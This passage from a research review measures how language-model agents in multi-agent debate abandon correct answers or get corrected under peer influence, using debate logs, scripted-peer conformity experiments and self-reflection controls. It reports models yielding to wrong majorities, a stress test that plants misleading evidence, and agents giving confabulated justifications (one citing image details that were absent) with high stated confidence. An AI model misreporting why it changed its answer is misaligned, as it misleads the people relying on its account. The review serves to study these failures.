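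*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports a far larger surplus of corrections in 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro. Three copies of one model answered each question and then debated for three rounds. In the 6,525 debates among open models, 251 groups went from a right majority to a wrong one and 804 went from wrong to right, so group accuracy rose by 8.5 points. The open models were small and included the Llama-3.1-8B that Wynn and colleagues used.

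The prompt may explain some of the difference. Wynn and colleagues asked each agent to use its peers' reasoning as advice and give an updated answer. Li and colleagues told each agent to defend its position unless it found a genuine logical error in its own reasoning, which gives a correct agent a reason to keep its answer. The experiments also differed in their questions, in the number of rounds and in whether agents of different ability debated each other, so these two results don't show how much the prompt mattered.

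Whether debate raises accuracy also depends on starting accuracy. Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, began with a correct majority on 50.6% of its questions. It lost 10.2% of those majorities and corrected 16.3% of the wrong ones, which raised accuracy to 53.5%. A group that began at 90% would have become less accurate if its majorities had changed at the same two rates. The questions were also unusual, since Li and colleagues drew them from a pool on which Phi-4-mini readily changed its answers when challenged.

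These figures are weaker evidence about correct minorities than their size suggests, because Li and colleagues counted changes in the majority answer instead of each agent's answer. When two agents share a wrong answer, a third that is right can switch to it without changing the group's verdict, so the 251 don't include that loss. If the correct agent persuades the others, the debate is counted among the 804, but so is a debate in which all three agents began wrong and found the answer later. The count shows that debate often improved the group's answer, but not how often a correct minority survived.

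Overall accuracy hides much of this movement. In one run, a group of three GLM-4.6 agents began with a correct majority on 152 of 200 questions. Debate made six of those majorities wrong and corrected five of the other 48 answers, so accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%. The number of changed answers is also a poor guide to harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, 0.705 and 0.726, but Llama groups lost 8.5% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.2% for Sonnet groups.

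The balance also depends on the task, even for a single model. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) reports switching rates for Qwen3-8B on questions chosen because the agents shared a misconception. Without the confidence weighting the paper proposes, agents that were right switched to a wrong answer 3.8% of the time on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and 33.3% of the time on economics questions. One plausible reason is that errors in an economics argument can be harder to see than errors in algebra, which an agent can check line by line.

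*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found a similar spread on a different task, deciding whether a source supports a piece of text. When a debating panel's label differed from a single reference model's, the panel was right 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third. These figures don't track one agent changing its answer, and replacing the reference model reversed some of the paper's comparisons.

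### Where an agent stood before the exchange

A count of answer changes better isolates correct minorities if it records whether each agent agreed with its peers beforehand. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) does this with logic puzzles. Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role from the players' statements about one another.

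Each agent in a team of three or four first proposed a full solution separately. The team then debated one player at a time, and after each debate every agent wrote a new solution for the whole puzzle. At the end, a vote decided each player's role, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 settled ties.

For each player under discussion, an agent could start in one of four positions:

- right, with the majority
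- wrong, with the majority
- right, in the minority
- wrong, in the minority

Wu and colleagues kept a separate category for cases where the agents had no clear majority.

Agents that started right and in the majority ended right in more than 97% of cases, whichever model they ran on. Agents that started wrong and in the majority ended right in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. The 3.6% measures how seldom agents recovered from a wrong answer, though some later work cites it as evidence that agents abandon correct judgments. Some of these agents had no right answer to copy, since a wrong majority in a team of three can include all three agents.

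Wu and colleagues plot the rates for agents in a minority in a heatmap and report that these agents kept a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. This is hard to explain if agents simply follow the majority, because such agents would always drop a right minority answer and would always correct a wrong one when the majority was right. Wu and colleagues interpret the pattern as a bias towards the agent's first position. It would also appear if agents worked through the puzzle again and those that had solved it once tended to solve it again.

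Open disagreement seems to have been less harmful than a shared mistake. In a regression over 745 games, teams that began without a clear majority got about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right by the end, after controlling for initial accuracy, puzzle size and several other factors. Teams rarely reversed a wrong majority, but of all the transitions, these reversals had the strongest positive association with a good final result.

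Wu and colleagues also tried to measure whether agents followed good arguments. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to rate the reasons that agents gave for agreeing or disagreeing, then checked whether each agent had sided with the highly rated ones. Agents that had done so ended up with the correct answer more than 90% of the time, while most of the others were correct less than 55% of the time. However, the rating prompt included the correct solution, so DeepSeek-R1 could mark an argument down because its conclusion was wrong. The result is therefore circular to some extent, because siding with highly rated reasons partly meant siding with the correct answer.

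Despite any losses to wrong majorities, debate produced some of its largest gains on the puzzles. The vote was correct on 17.3% of four-player puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. Accuracy rose from 6.0% to 46.7% with six players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. The initial vote was a low baseline, since the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-player puzzles alone. But the agents' average also rose, to 77.1%, which the supervisor's tie-breaking cannot explain.

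Extra reasoning might explain the gains that Wu and colleagues found. An agent in a four-player puzzle wrote at least four more complete solutions after its first. The study had no self-reflection control, in which an agent makes the same number of attempts without seeing any peer's answer, so the gains may come from the peers' arguments, repeated work on a hard puzzle, or both.

### Split verdicts among small judges

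*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports one of the few direct measurements of how often agents that are right in a divided group get swayed. Each agent acted as a judge, reading a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, then deciding whether the solution was correct. In a debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B, the correct agent was swayed in 35–40% of the cases that began with a split verdict.

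The agents that gave way had the reference answer in their prompt, so lack of knowledge is not the obvious explanation. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little content to examine. An agent critiquing another may then pass on a confident wrong verdict instead of exposing an error.

The rate applies only to split cases, and we can't tell which change was more common without the matching rate for wrong agents. Over 64,824 verdicts, the debating group was right 87.0% of the time and a single Qwen3-4B judge 87.8%, a small difference of about 500 verdicts. Debate may not account for the whole difference, because the three copies ran with different amounts of randomness. But in all seven debates that Laddha and colleagues ran with their standard limit on reply length, the group scored below its best member alone.

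### Models released in 2026

On questions with right answers, flip counts for models released in 2026 mostly cover the smaller models. In experiments by Li and colleagues, groups of GPT-5.4-mini agents lost one right majority in 200 MMLU-Pro debates. On GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 10 right majorities and corrected 47 wrong ones. Mistral Small 4 lost 20 and corrected 21 on the same questions. Its net gain of one becomes a net loss of one if the four questions without a valid starting majority are left out.

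Stronger models seem to change their answers less often in both directions. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) reports that stronger models changed their answers less often between the first answer and the first round of debate. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to medium. The share of right majorities it lost fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, and the share of wrong majorities it corrected fell from 16.0% to 12.2%.

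*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports a much worse result from a deliberate stress test. Each team contained GPT-5.6 Luna and two older open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Phi-4. The test used medical and cybersecurity questions that all three models answered correctly from the original evidence. It then added a true but misleading sentence known to change Luna's answer, and gave the altered evidence to the whole team. The sample contained 232 teams whose vote was right before the debate and 232 whose vote was wrong. After the debate, 55 of the teams that had been right were wrong, and only 11 of those that had been wrong were right.

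The two groups were the same size, so right answers can't have been lost more often simply because there were more of them. The selection still made harm more likely, because every agent read the same sentence, chosen because it could mislead one of them, and a wrong peer could therefore cite evidence for its mistake. Ordinary benchmark questions need not contain misleading evidence, so the rates would probably be lower there.

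Some of the newest models rarely changed their answers when they debated questions with no right answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 political and social questions among members of the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The agents' final choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Instructions about tone changed how the agents wrote much more than what they chose. Agents reported strong agreement with a peer in at least 70.7% of replies when told to be friendly, and in at most 19.3% when told to be hostile.

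Agreement in the text of a debate is therefore a poor substitute for a record of each agent's answer. Qian's result does not show that the same models would keep a correct answer to a factual question. An opinion question has no error to find, so even a very receptive agent would have less reason to switch.

### Ties, missing answers and causes

How a researcher treats ties can decide whether debate appears to help. In one of Li and colleagues' follow-up experiments, three copies of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, worked on 1,324 hard maths problems. Debate turned 72 correct majorities wrong and 22 wrong majorities correct. Accuracy still rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, because the groups had begun without a majority on 207 problems and at least 91 of these ended with a correct majority.

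Comparing 72 losses with 22 corrections would lead to the opposite conclusion about the same debates. The result also fits the puzzle experiments, where teams without a starting majority did comparatively well. A lone correct agent may persuade two peers more easily when they disagree with each other than when they share a mistake, although some of these groups may have started with no correct agent.

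The main MMLU-Pro counts used a different rule and broke ties alphabetically. Alphabetical order decided about one in ten majorities in the debates for which Li and colleagues released full answers. The counts also depend on a script that finds each answer in the text of a reply. When Li and colleagues tightened the script's rules for finding answers, 55 of the 957 debates they could still classify changed category. In the MMLU-Pro debates with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the script found no initial answer in 41 and no final answer in 17. If a missing initial answer counts as wrong and the script finds a correct answer later, the count gains a correction even though the agent may have been right throughout.

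Even a perfect record of an answer change does not show whether the number of peers or their arguments caused it. The length of the arguments may matter too. *Learning from Self-Debate* describes MATH500 debates in which wrong solutions were consistently longer than right ones, and agents moved towards the wrong ones, which lowered accuracy. These debates therefore can't show whether short wrong solutions would have been just as persuasive.

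Wynn and colleagues found that agents with the correct answer were most likely to abandon it when no peer agreed with them. This finding is just as ambiguous, because those agents also tend to face harder questions. A count of answer changes doesn't distinguish an agent that gave in to the others from one that would have changed its answer on its own.

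## Experiments with constructed majorities and single wrong peers

Researchers can test what makes an agent yield to its peers by writing the peers' answers themselves. Only one agent in such an experiment is a real run of a model. The peers are text in its prompt, so researchers can repeat a question and change only how many peers disagree, whether they are right, or what reasons they give. The design follows Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people often abandoned a correct judgement after a whole group contradicted them.

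### Six peers who agree

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared how easily agreeing peers mislead an agent that is right and correct one that is wrong. They tested four open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. The agent first answered alone. With its own answer still in the conversation, it then read six short lines from peers, such as "Mary: I go with (B)", which gave no reasons, and answered again.

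In one condition all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and in another all six gave the right one. The baseline was a split group, in which three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. The table shows how often agents flipped.

| Model | Harmful flips, split peers | Harmful flips, all peers wrong | Beneficial flips, split peers | Beneficial flips, all peers right |
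|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful rate by 47 points, while unanimous right peers raised the beneficial rate by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead an agent much more easily than they correct it. They also note that the two rates come from different questions, and that the questions an agent first gets wrong are probably harder.

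The baseline exaggerates the difference because the right answer leads by three votes to one in the split group. Those peers already support the right agents and correct many of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate rose by 91 points and its beneficial rate by 43, but the split group had already corrected more than half of its wrong answers, so the beneficial rate had less room to rise. When all the peers agreed, Qwen took up the right answer slightly more often than the wrong one.

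In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) later tested the same four models and two smaller ones on the same pool of questions. They compared scripted peers with a more neutral baseline, a plain request to double-check. That request alone made agents drop 10.3% of their right answers and correct 7.6% of their wrong ones. When six numbered people agreed on a wrong answer, agents dropped 57.4% of their right answers, and when six agreed on the right answer, agents corrected 55.5% of their wrong ones. The two increases over the baseline are almost equal, at 47 and 48 percentage points, even though Hu and Qu had picked the wrong answer that each model found most plausible.

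A third experiment had mostly the opposite result. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 hard reasoning and language questions. In two of its protocols, six peers answer first and the agent answers last. The paper reports how often right peers corrected a wrong agent and how often wrong peers misled a right one for seven open models, and in six of them correction was more frequent. For example, Llama3-70B corrected 35.9% of its wrong answers when the peers were right and lost 14.7% of its right answers when they were wrong. The agents in BenchForm don't see their own earlier answer, so nothing in the prompt ties them to a first mistake. Together, the three experiments don't support a general rule that peers mislead more easily than they correct.

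Qu and colleagues also studied agents that started with a wrong answer and then saw six peers agree on a wrong answer. The agents switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. Switching from one wrong answer to another can make a correct minority lose the vote.

### Adding wrong peers and allies

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* shows more clearly how much each extra peer matters. It covers 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading the scripted peers' answers. The table gives the average share of right answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions without multiple-choice options.

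| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

On MMLU, the first wrong peer causes the loss of about as many right answers as the next three combined, and on the other two datasets it causes the loss of more than the next three combined. Including one right peer in the group reduces the loss by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 points on SimpleQA.

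Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to stick with. To reduce their influence, the same study separately analyzed the correct answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. The models also had to answer without first working through the question, so they had no new reasoning to weigh against the group's answers.

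Accuracy predicted these losses, but model size didn't. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the rate at which they gave up correct answers was −0.92. That rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% among individual models on MMLU, so the average over 23 models is a poor estimate for any one of them.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* varied the number of allies, peers who share the agent's right answer, in a group of seven. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time with no ally, 4.3% with two and 1.3% with three. Models with up to 4 billion parameters benefited little from allies while their side was outnumbered, adopting the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no ally and 25.2% with two. Their rate fell to 15.2% with three allies, when the two sides were equal in number, and to 3.5% with four.

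The same jump appears when the agent starts out wrong. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent gave a wrong answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. They then showed the agent four peers' answers, without reasons, and varied how many were right.

| Right peers out of four | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One right peer against three who share a wrong answer adds only 8.4 points, while a second right peer adds 47.2. The first step is the cleanest comparison because only the fourth peer's answer changes. In the later steps, the number of wrong peers also falls as the number of right peers rises.

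The three measured steps are 8.4, 47.2 and 28.0 points, and their margins of error don't overlap. They look more like the S-shaped curve of the latent-concept model than the equal steps the Dirichlet model predicts here.

The experiment measures how well a correct minority persuades others. Hao and colleagues also tested whether members of a correct minority keep their own answers. They took 14,055 cases in which both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had been right, and showed each model three peers who shared a wrong answer and one who was right, so the model was in a correct minority of two out of five. GPT-4o gave up its right answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%.

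With the same three-to-one split among the peers, GPT-4o agents that started right nearly always stayed right, and most of those that started wrong stayed wrong. But the questions were very different. The agents that started wrong were answering questions that had divided the group, while those that started right were mostly answering easier ones that two different models could answer.

### One wrong peer with an argument

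Peers in a real debate also give reasons. To test how much these reasons add to a peer's influence, Hao and colleagues showed an agent one peer with a fixed wrong answer and varied what the peer wrote to support it. The table shows how often the agent chose the peer's answer across 500 cases for each model.

| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
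| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that don't address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible wrong argument persuaded all three models more often than anything else the peer wrote. General remarks, such as that an option fits the overall direction of the question, had no consistent effect. Compared with the answer alone, they raised the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the peer's answer by 13 points but lowered DeepSeek's by 12. The wrong arguments were also the longest messages, so length may account for some of their effect. Length alone evidently doesn't persuade DeepSeek, since the general remarks were longer than the answer alone but persuaded it less often.

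The rates in this table are much higher than ordinary debate would produce because Hao and colleagues took the cases from questions on which GPT-4o agents appeared to have switched from right to wrong after reading their peers' reasoning. The sample therefore overrepresents questions on which GPT-4o is especially likely to be misled, so the other two models' lower rates do not prove that they resist wrong peers better in general.

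The prompt also listed the right answer as the agent's previous one, but this was true in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the same wrong answer that the peer now offered, so in some cases where it seemed to be persuaded, it may have just returned to its original answer. This can't explain most of the effect, because in a second version of the experiment, agents chose the wrong answer 8.2% of the time when they saw no peer and 63.6% of the time after a peer had merely stated it. But an agent that had first picked the wrong answer was probably easier to persuade than one that had found the right answer itself.

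Reasons had less effect when they were short. In the study of 23 models, the share of right answers lost on MMLU rose from 22.8% when four wrong peers only stated their answer to 24.9% when each added a one-line reason. The loss fell to 18.6% when the peers said they were certain.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines how much of a message's effect comes from its conclusion by changing the conclusion of a message that one agent passes to another. In all 11 settings tested, changing a right conclusion to a wrong one lowered the second agent's accuracy, and changing a wrong one to a right one restored it. When agents changed from right to wrong, 94% of the new answers matched the peer's mistake. If the message had only confused the second agent, its new answers would have been more scattered.

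### Peers with a record

An agent might give more weight to peers who have been right before. BenchForm tests this by showing the agent earlier questions and everyone's answers before the current question. In its Trust protocol, six peers answer the earlier questions correctly and then agree on a wrong answer to the current one. In its Doubt protocol, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and then agree on the right answer. Nobody tells the agent which of the earlier answers were correct.

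Weng and colleagues' conformity rate for these protocols is

(questions answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers) / (questions answered correctly alone).

This is the earlier harmful rate h, except that the agent gives a new answer instead of revising its old one. The name is misleading for the Doubt protocol, where the peers are right, so an agent that switches from a right answer to a wrong one has disagreed with the group. The table shows the rate for the largest model in each of five series.

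| Model | Peers wrong, no record | Trust: peers wrong after being right | Doubt: peers right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The peers' good record made their wrong answer much more persuasive to Llama3-70B and GPT-4o, but less so to Gemma2-27B. The Doubt protocol had the larger effect on three of the five models. Llama3-70B dropped 70% of its right answers even though all six peers agreed with it.

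The agent may disagree with its peers in the Doubt protocol because it distrusts them, or because it is copying a pattern in the prompt. In the examples that Weng and colleagues print for this protocol, the agent's own earlier answers are right and its peers' are wrong, so the prompt contains several rounds in which the agent disagrees with everyone. A language model that continued this pattern would disagree again, even if it didn't distrust its peers. In the Trust protocol, continuing the pattern would lead it to agree.

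BenchForm's independence rate is the share of the questions an agent answers correctly alone that it also answers correctly under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. An agent that habitually copies its peers fails under Trust, and one that habitually contradicts them fails under Doubt, so neither can score high. Qwen2-72B scored 57.6%, Llama3-70B 28.6% and Qwen2-7B 19.6%. Because the rate covers only questions the agent can already answer alone, an agent that ignored its peers completely would score as well as one that judged them carefully.

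Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority among the six peers. In the Doubt protocol, Llama3-70B lost 69.9% of its right answers when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. Shortening the peers' record from five earlier questions to one lowered the rate by only about seven points. This comparison is biased towards majority size, because each peer who left the majority also had the opposite record from the rest, so a smaller majority meant both fewer votes and a more mixed record. In one test, however, Qwen2-72B lost more right answers when one of the six peers dissented than when all agreed.

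Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, define a peer's record differently, by how often it has agreed with the agent, so a peer can build a strong record without being right. When scripted peers proposed the wrong answer most plausible to Qwen2.5-14B, the model kept 67.5% of its right answers if the peers had never agreed with it before and 54.0% if they always had. A record of agreement also made peers somewhat better at correcting mistakes, raising the share of wrong answers that Qwen changed to the right one from 67.1% to 72.5%.

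Song and colleagues also had the peers give the wrong answer that the model found least plausible. Qwen kept 73.6% of its right answers when the peers had never agreed with it before, 6 points more than when they gave the most plausible wrong answer. It kept only 51.2% when the peers had always agreed with it, so the least plausible answer was then at least as damaging as the most plausible one. Peers that have always agreed with a model can apparently persuade it to accept an answer it would hardly consider on its own.

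### One peer who repeats a wrong answer

An agent in a long debate may face a single peer who gives the same wrong answer in every round. The repetition adds no new evidence, but in the Dirichlet model, one peer answering 80 in six rounds counts as much as six peers each answering 80 once.

Hu and Qu come closest to separating the effect of repeating an answer from the effect of more people giving it, though only within a single prompt. They showed Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B a wrong answer on one, two, three or six lines. In one version, the line "The answer is X" was repeated with no speaker, and in the other, each line came from a different named person.

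| Lines with the wrong answer | Same line, no speaker | Different named speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% of right answers lost | 51.3% of right answers lost |
| 6 | 74.7% of right answers lost | 62.7% of right answers lost |

Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text can imitate the pressure of a majority, but in this experiment repetition made the text less effective. Although the repeated line did more damage than the named speakers at both lengths, it was most effective when it appeared once. Five more copies lowered its effect by 17 points, perhaps because six identical lines look like a fault in the prompt, whereas five more speakers raised the speakers' effect by 11 points.

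The effect of the single line still needs explaining, since it moved the models far more than a named person did. Across all six models and seven sets of questions, agents dropped 66.5% of their right answers when a wrong answer was stated six times with no speaker, compared with 57.4% when numbered people gave it. Rewording each line made almost no difference. When Hu and Qu asserted an option that didn't exist, such as "(E)" on a question with options A to D, the rate fell to 15.2%. The models seem to have treated an answer in the prompt as information about the question, whether or not it was attributed to anyone. That weakens the case that they were deferring to a group, at least for models of this size.

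Neither version closely resembles a persistent peer. In a debate, a peer speaks once per round, and the agent writes a new answer between the peer's turns. The agent can then recheck its work, but it can also switch to the wrong answer and defend it as its own. Hu and Qu leave repetition across turns to later work. The earlier rounds in BenchForm don't test this either, because they concern other questions.

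### From scripted peers to a live debate

Scripted peers reveal causes that a debate's transcript can hide, since an agent's own explanation for changing its answer is unreliable. Weng and colleagues asked models why they had gone along with the group, or against it in the Doubt protocol. Llama3-70B admitted being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. Hu and Qu found that models usually justified their new answer with facts about the question and didn't mention the inserted lines. In an example from *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tests models that read images, an agent gave up a correct answer and defended the new one by describing three holes that weren't in the picture. It reported 99% confidence both before and after the change.

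Scripted experiments are much less useful for predicting how often debates lose right answers, because that depends on which groups of peers the right agents meet, and unanimous opposition is rare. In Hao and colleagues' live debates, 1,466 right agents had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Only 98 of them had no peer who agreed with them, while 768 had three of their four peers in agreement. A rate measured against six or seven unanimous wrong peers applies, at most, to those 98 agents.

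The choice of questions matters just as much. In the scripted test, GPT-4o gave up 5% of its right answers when one peer in four was right. In the live debates, right agents with one supporter among their four peers adopted a wrong peer's answer 41.6% of the time after seeing only the answers. The live figure is about eight times as high, even though it excludes agents that changed their answer when reconsidering alone and the three opposing peers didn't always share one answer. This is probably because the live questions were harder. They were all questions that had divided the agents, and the wrong answers were ones GPT-4o itself was prone to give. Assigning a wrong majority to easy questions creates correct minorities that would seldom arise in a live debate.

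Scripted peers also never change their answers. In a live debate, the correct agent may persuade an opponent in the same round that it wavers itself, and the next round then starts from a different split. An experiment that records only the agent's reply to fixed messages does not measure how a minority corrects its opponents, or how further correct answers are lost after one member of the minority switches sides.

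Some agents in a scripted experiment would have changed their answers even without peers. *Geometric Parrots* measured this by asking several models released in 2026 the same questions again with no peer's answer in view. GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned a right answer on 12.79% of items, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 almost never did. The same raw flip rate after scripted peers would therefore overstate the peers' influence more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

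## Would the agent have changed its answer anyway?

An agent that gives up a correct answer after reading its peers' responses might have given it up without reading them. Language models change many answers simply because they are asked the question again, which happens in every round of a debate.

Some changes that follow peer messages can't be conformity. When Hu and Qu showed small open models six named people who all backed the models' own correct answers, the models still dropped those answers 16.2% of the time. Qu and colleagues had six scripted peers say only that they were unsure, without suggesting an answer. The four models they tested still changed 25.3% of their answers on average, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to 44.3% for Mistral-7B.

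### How a self-reflection control works

A self-reflection control shows the agent the question and its round 0 answer again and asks it to reconsider, without showing it anything its peers wrote. If the agent changes its answer here too, its change in the debate is poor evidence of peer influence. The peers are the likelier cause if the agent keeps its answer in the control but adopts a peer's answer in the debate. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses the same control for numerical estimates, to separate a model's own drift from movement towards a peer.

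The control's result depends on how its request is worded. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 198 questions from GPQA, and it changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A control therefore has to use the same request as the debate prompt. Extra text can also matter. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models dropped 19.7% of their right answers after six neutral reminders such as "Please review the question carefully", nearly twice the share they dropped after a plain request to double-check.

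Even a well-matched control is noisy if each agent goes through it only once. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same GPQA questions three times, with identical prompts and the sampling temperature at zero, and any two of its answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. An agent that varies this much can happen to keep its answer in the control and change it in the debate, and the researcher will then count it as having followed its peers. The researcher can also miss an agent that its peers would have swayed, because an agent that changes its answer in the control is left out of the count. Running the control several times per agent would reduce both errors.

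### The same agent under three prompts

In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, the five GPT-4o agents disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Complete records exist for 1,040 of these, which gives 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the agent reconsidered its round 0 answer in three separate runs. In one run it saw only that answer, in another it also saw its peers' answers, and in the third it saw both their answers and their reasoning.

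| What the agent saw | Changed its answer | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Its own previous answer | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Peers' answers as well | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning as well | 50.6% | 45.9% |

At round 0, 36.9% of the agents' answers to these questions were right. That share rose by 9.0 percentage points after debate, but it rose by 5.3 points in the control, where agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers. In the control, agents corrected 727 wrong answers and changed 452 right ones to wrong ones. Without this comparison, the whole 9.0-point gain would have been attributed to debate. The peers' answers and reasoning added 3.7 points, and that gain didn't show up in the accuracy of the group's vote.

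The second flip rate is only about 10 percentage points higher than the first, but that net difference leaves out changes that cancel each other. Of the 2,436 agents that changed their answer after seeing their peers' answers, 1,342 had also changed it alone, though not always to the same answer, and 1,094 had not. Another 581 agents changed their answer alone but kept it after seeing their peers' answers. If peers had no effect and every change were due to chance, the 1,094 and the 581 would be roughly equal. The excess suggests that peers did influence some agents, but the 581 suggest that many of the 1,094 may have changed by chance. Some of the 581 probably also differed by chance, and others may have kept their answer because a peer agreed with them.

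Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when they saw no peer answers, 960 (29.3%) adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Another 487 kept their answer when they saw only the peers' answers but adopted a peer's once they could also read the reasoning. Of those 487 changes, 166 were harmful, 146 were beneficial and 175 went from one wrong answer to another, so reading the reasoning didn't clearly move agents towards correct answers.

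The control matters more for some models than others. On MMLU-Pro questions where a model's own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. After seeing its peers' answers, Qwen3-Plus changed 47.8%. Seeing those answers seems to have made it less likely to change its own, but without the control, the 47.8% would look like heavy conformity.

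### Whether the peers misled or corrected

Among agents that kept their answer when working alone, peers misled 20.1% of the right ones and corrected 19.3% of the wrong ones. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a right agent on a disputed question always has a wrong peer to follow, whereas 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no right peer. Among the other 920 wrong agents, peers corrected 37.9%, nearly twice the rate at which they misled right agents.

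That comparison is now biased in the other direction, because the right agents had more support. Among the right agents, 52% had the support of three of their four peers, compared with only 29% of the 920 wrong agents. Agents with more support change their answers less, so Hao and colleagues compared agents with the same number of supporters. The table covers the 1,466 right agents and the 920 wrong agents that had at least one right peer.

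| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Misled by answers | Corrected by answers | Misled by answers and reasoning | Corrected by answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

To get one figure for each direction, they took a weighted average of the rows:

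standardised rate = Σₛ wₛ rₛ,

where rₛ is the rate for agents with s supporters and wₛ is the share of all 2,386 agents that had s supporters. The weights are 11.6%, 19.2%, 25.8% and 43.5%. Using the same weights for both groups gives a harmful rate of 24.4% and a beneficial rate of 33.1% when agents saw only answers. The difference is 8.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 13.4. It is almost the same, 8.3 points, when they also saw reasoning.

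The bottom row is the fairest test because exactly one peer disagrees with the agent in both cases. Agents that shared a wrong answer switched to a lone peer's right answer 18.9% of the time, while agents that were right switched to a lone peer's wrong answer 6.3% of the time. The first rate fell to 14.8% when agents also saw their peers' reasoning, perhaps because each agent then read three arguments for its own wrong answer.

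The comparison between right and wrong agents is less even in the top row. A right agent with no supporters faces four wrong peers, and adopting any of their answers counts as harm. A wrong agent with no supporters might face one right peer and three peers with other wrong answers, and only adopting the right answer counts as correction. This lowers the beneficial rate, so the row can't show that isolated agents are easier to mislead than to correct. It does show that a right agent with no supporters is easily swayed. Of the 98 that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 94 gave it up after reading their peers' reasoning.

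A higher beneficial rate doesn't prove that agents recognise the right answer when they see it. Wrong agents may have been less sure of themselves, since they also switched more readily to another wrong answer. Of the 1,811 wrong agents, 36.7% adopted a peer's answer, right or wrong, compared with 20.1% of the right agents. The standardised comparison also covers only one model, answering multiple-choice questions with one round of exchange.

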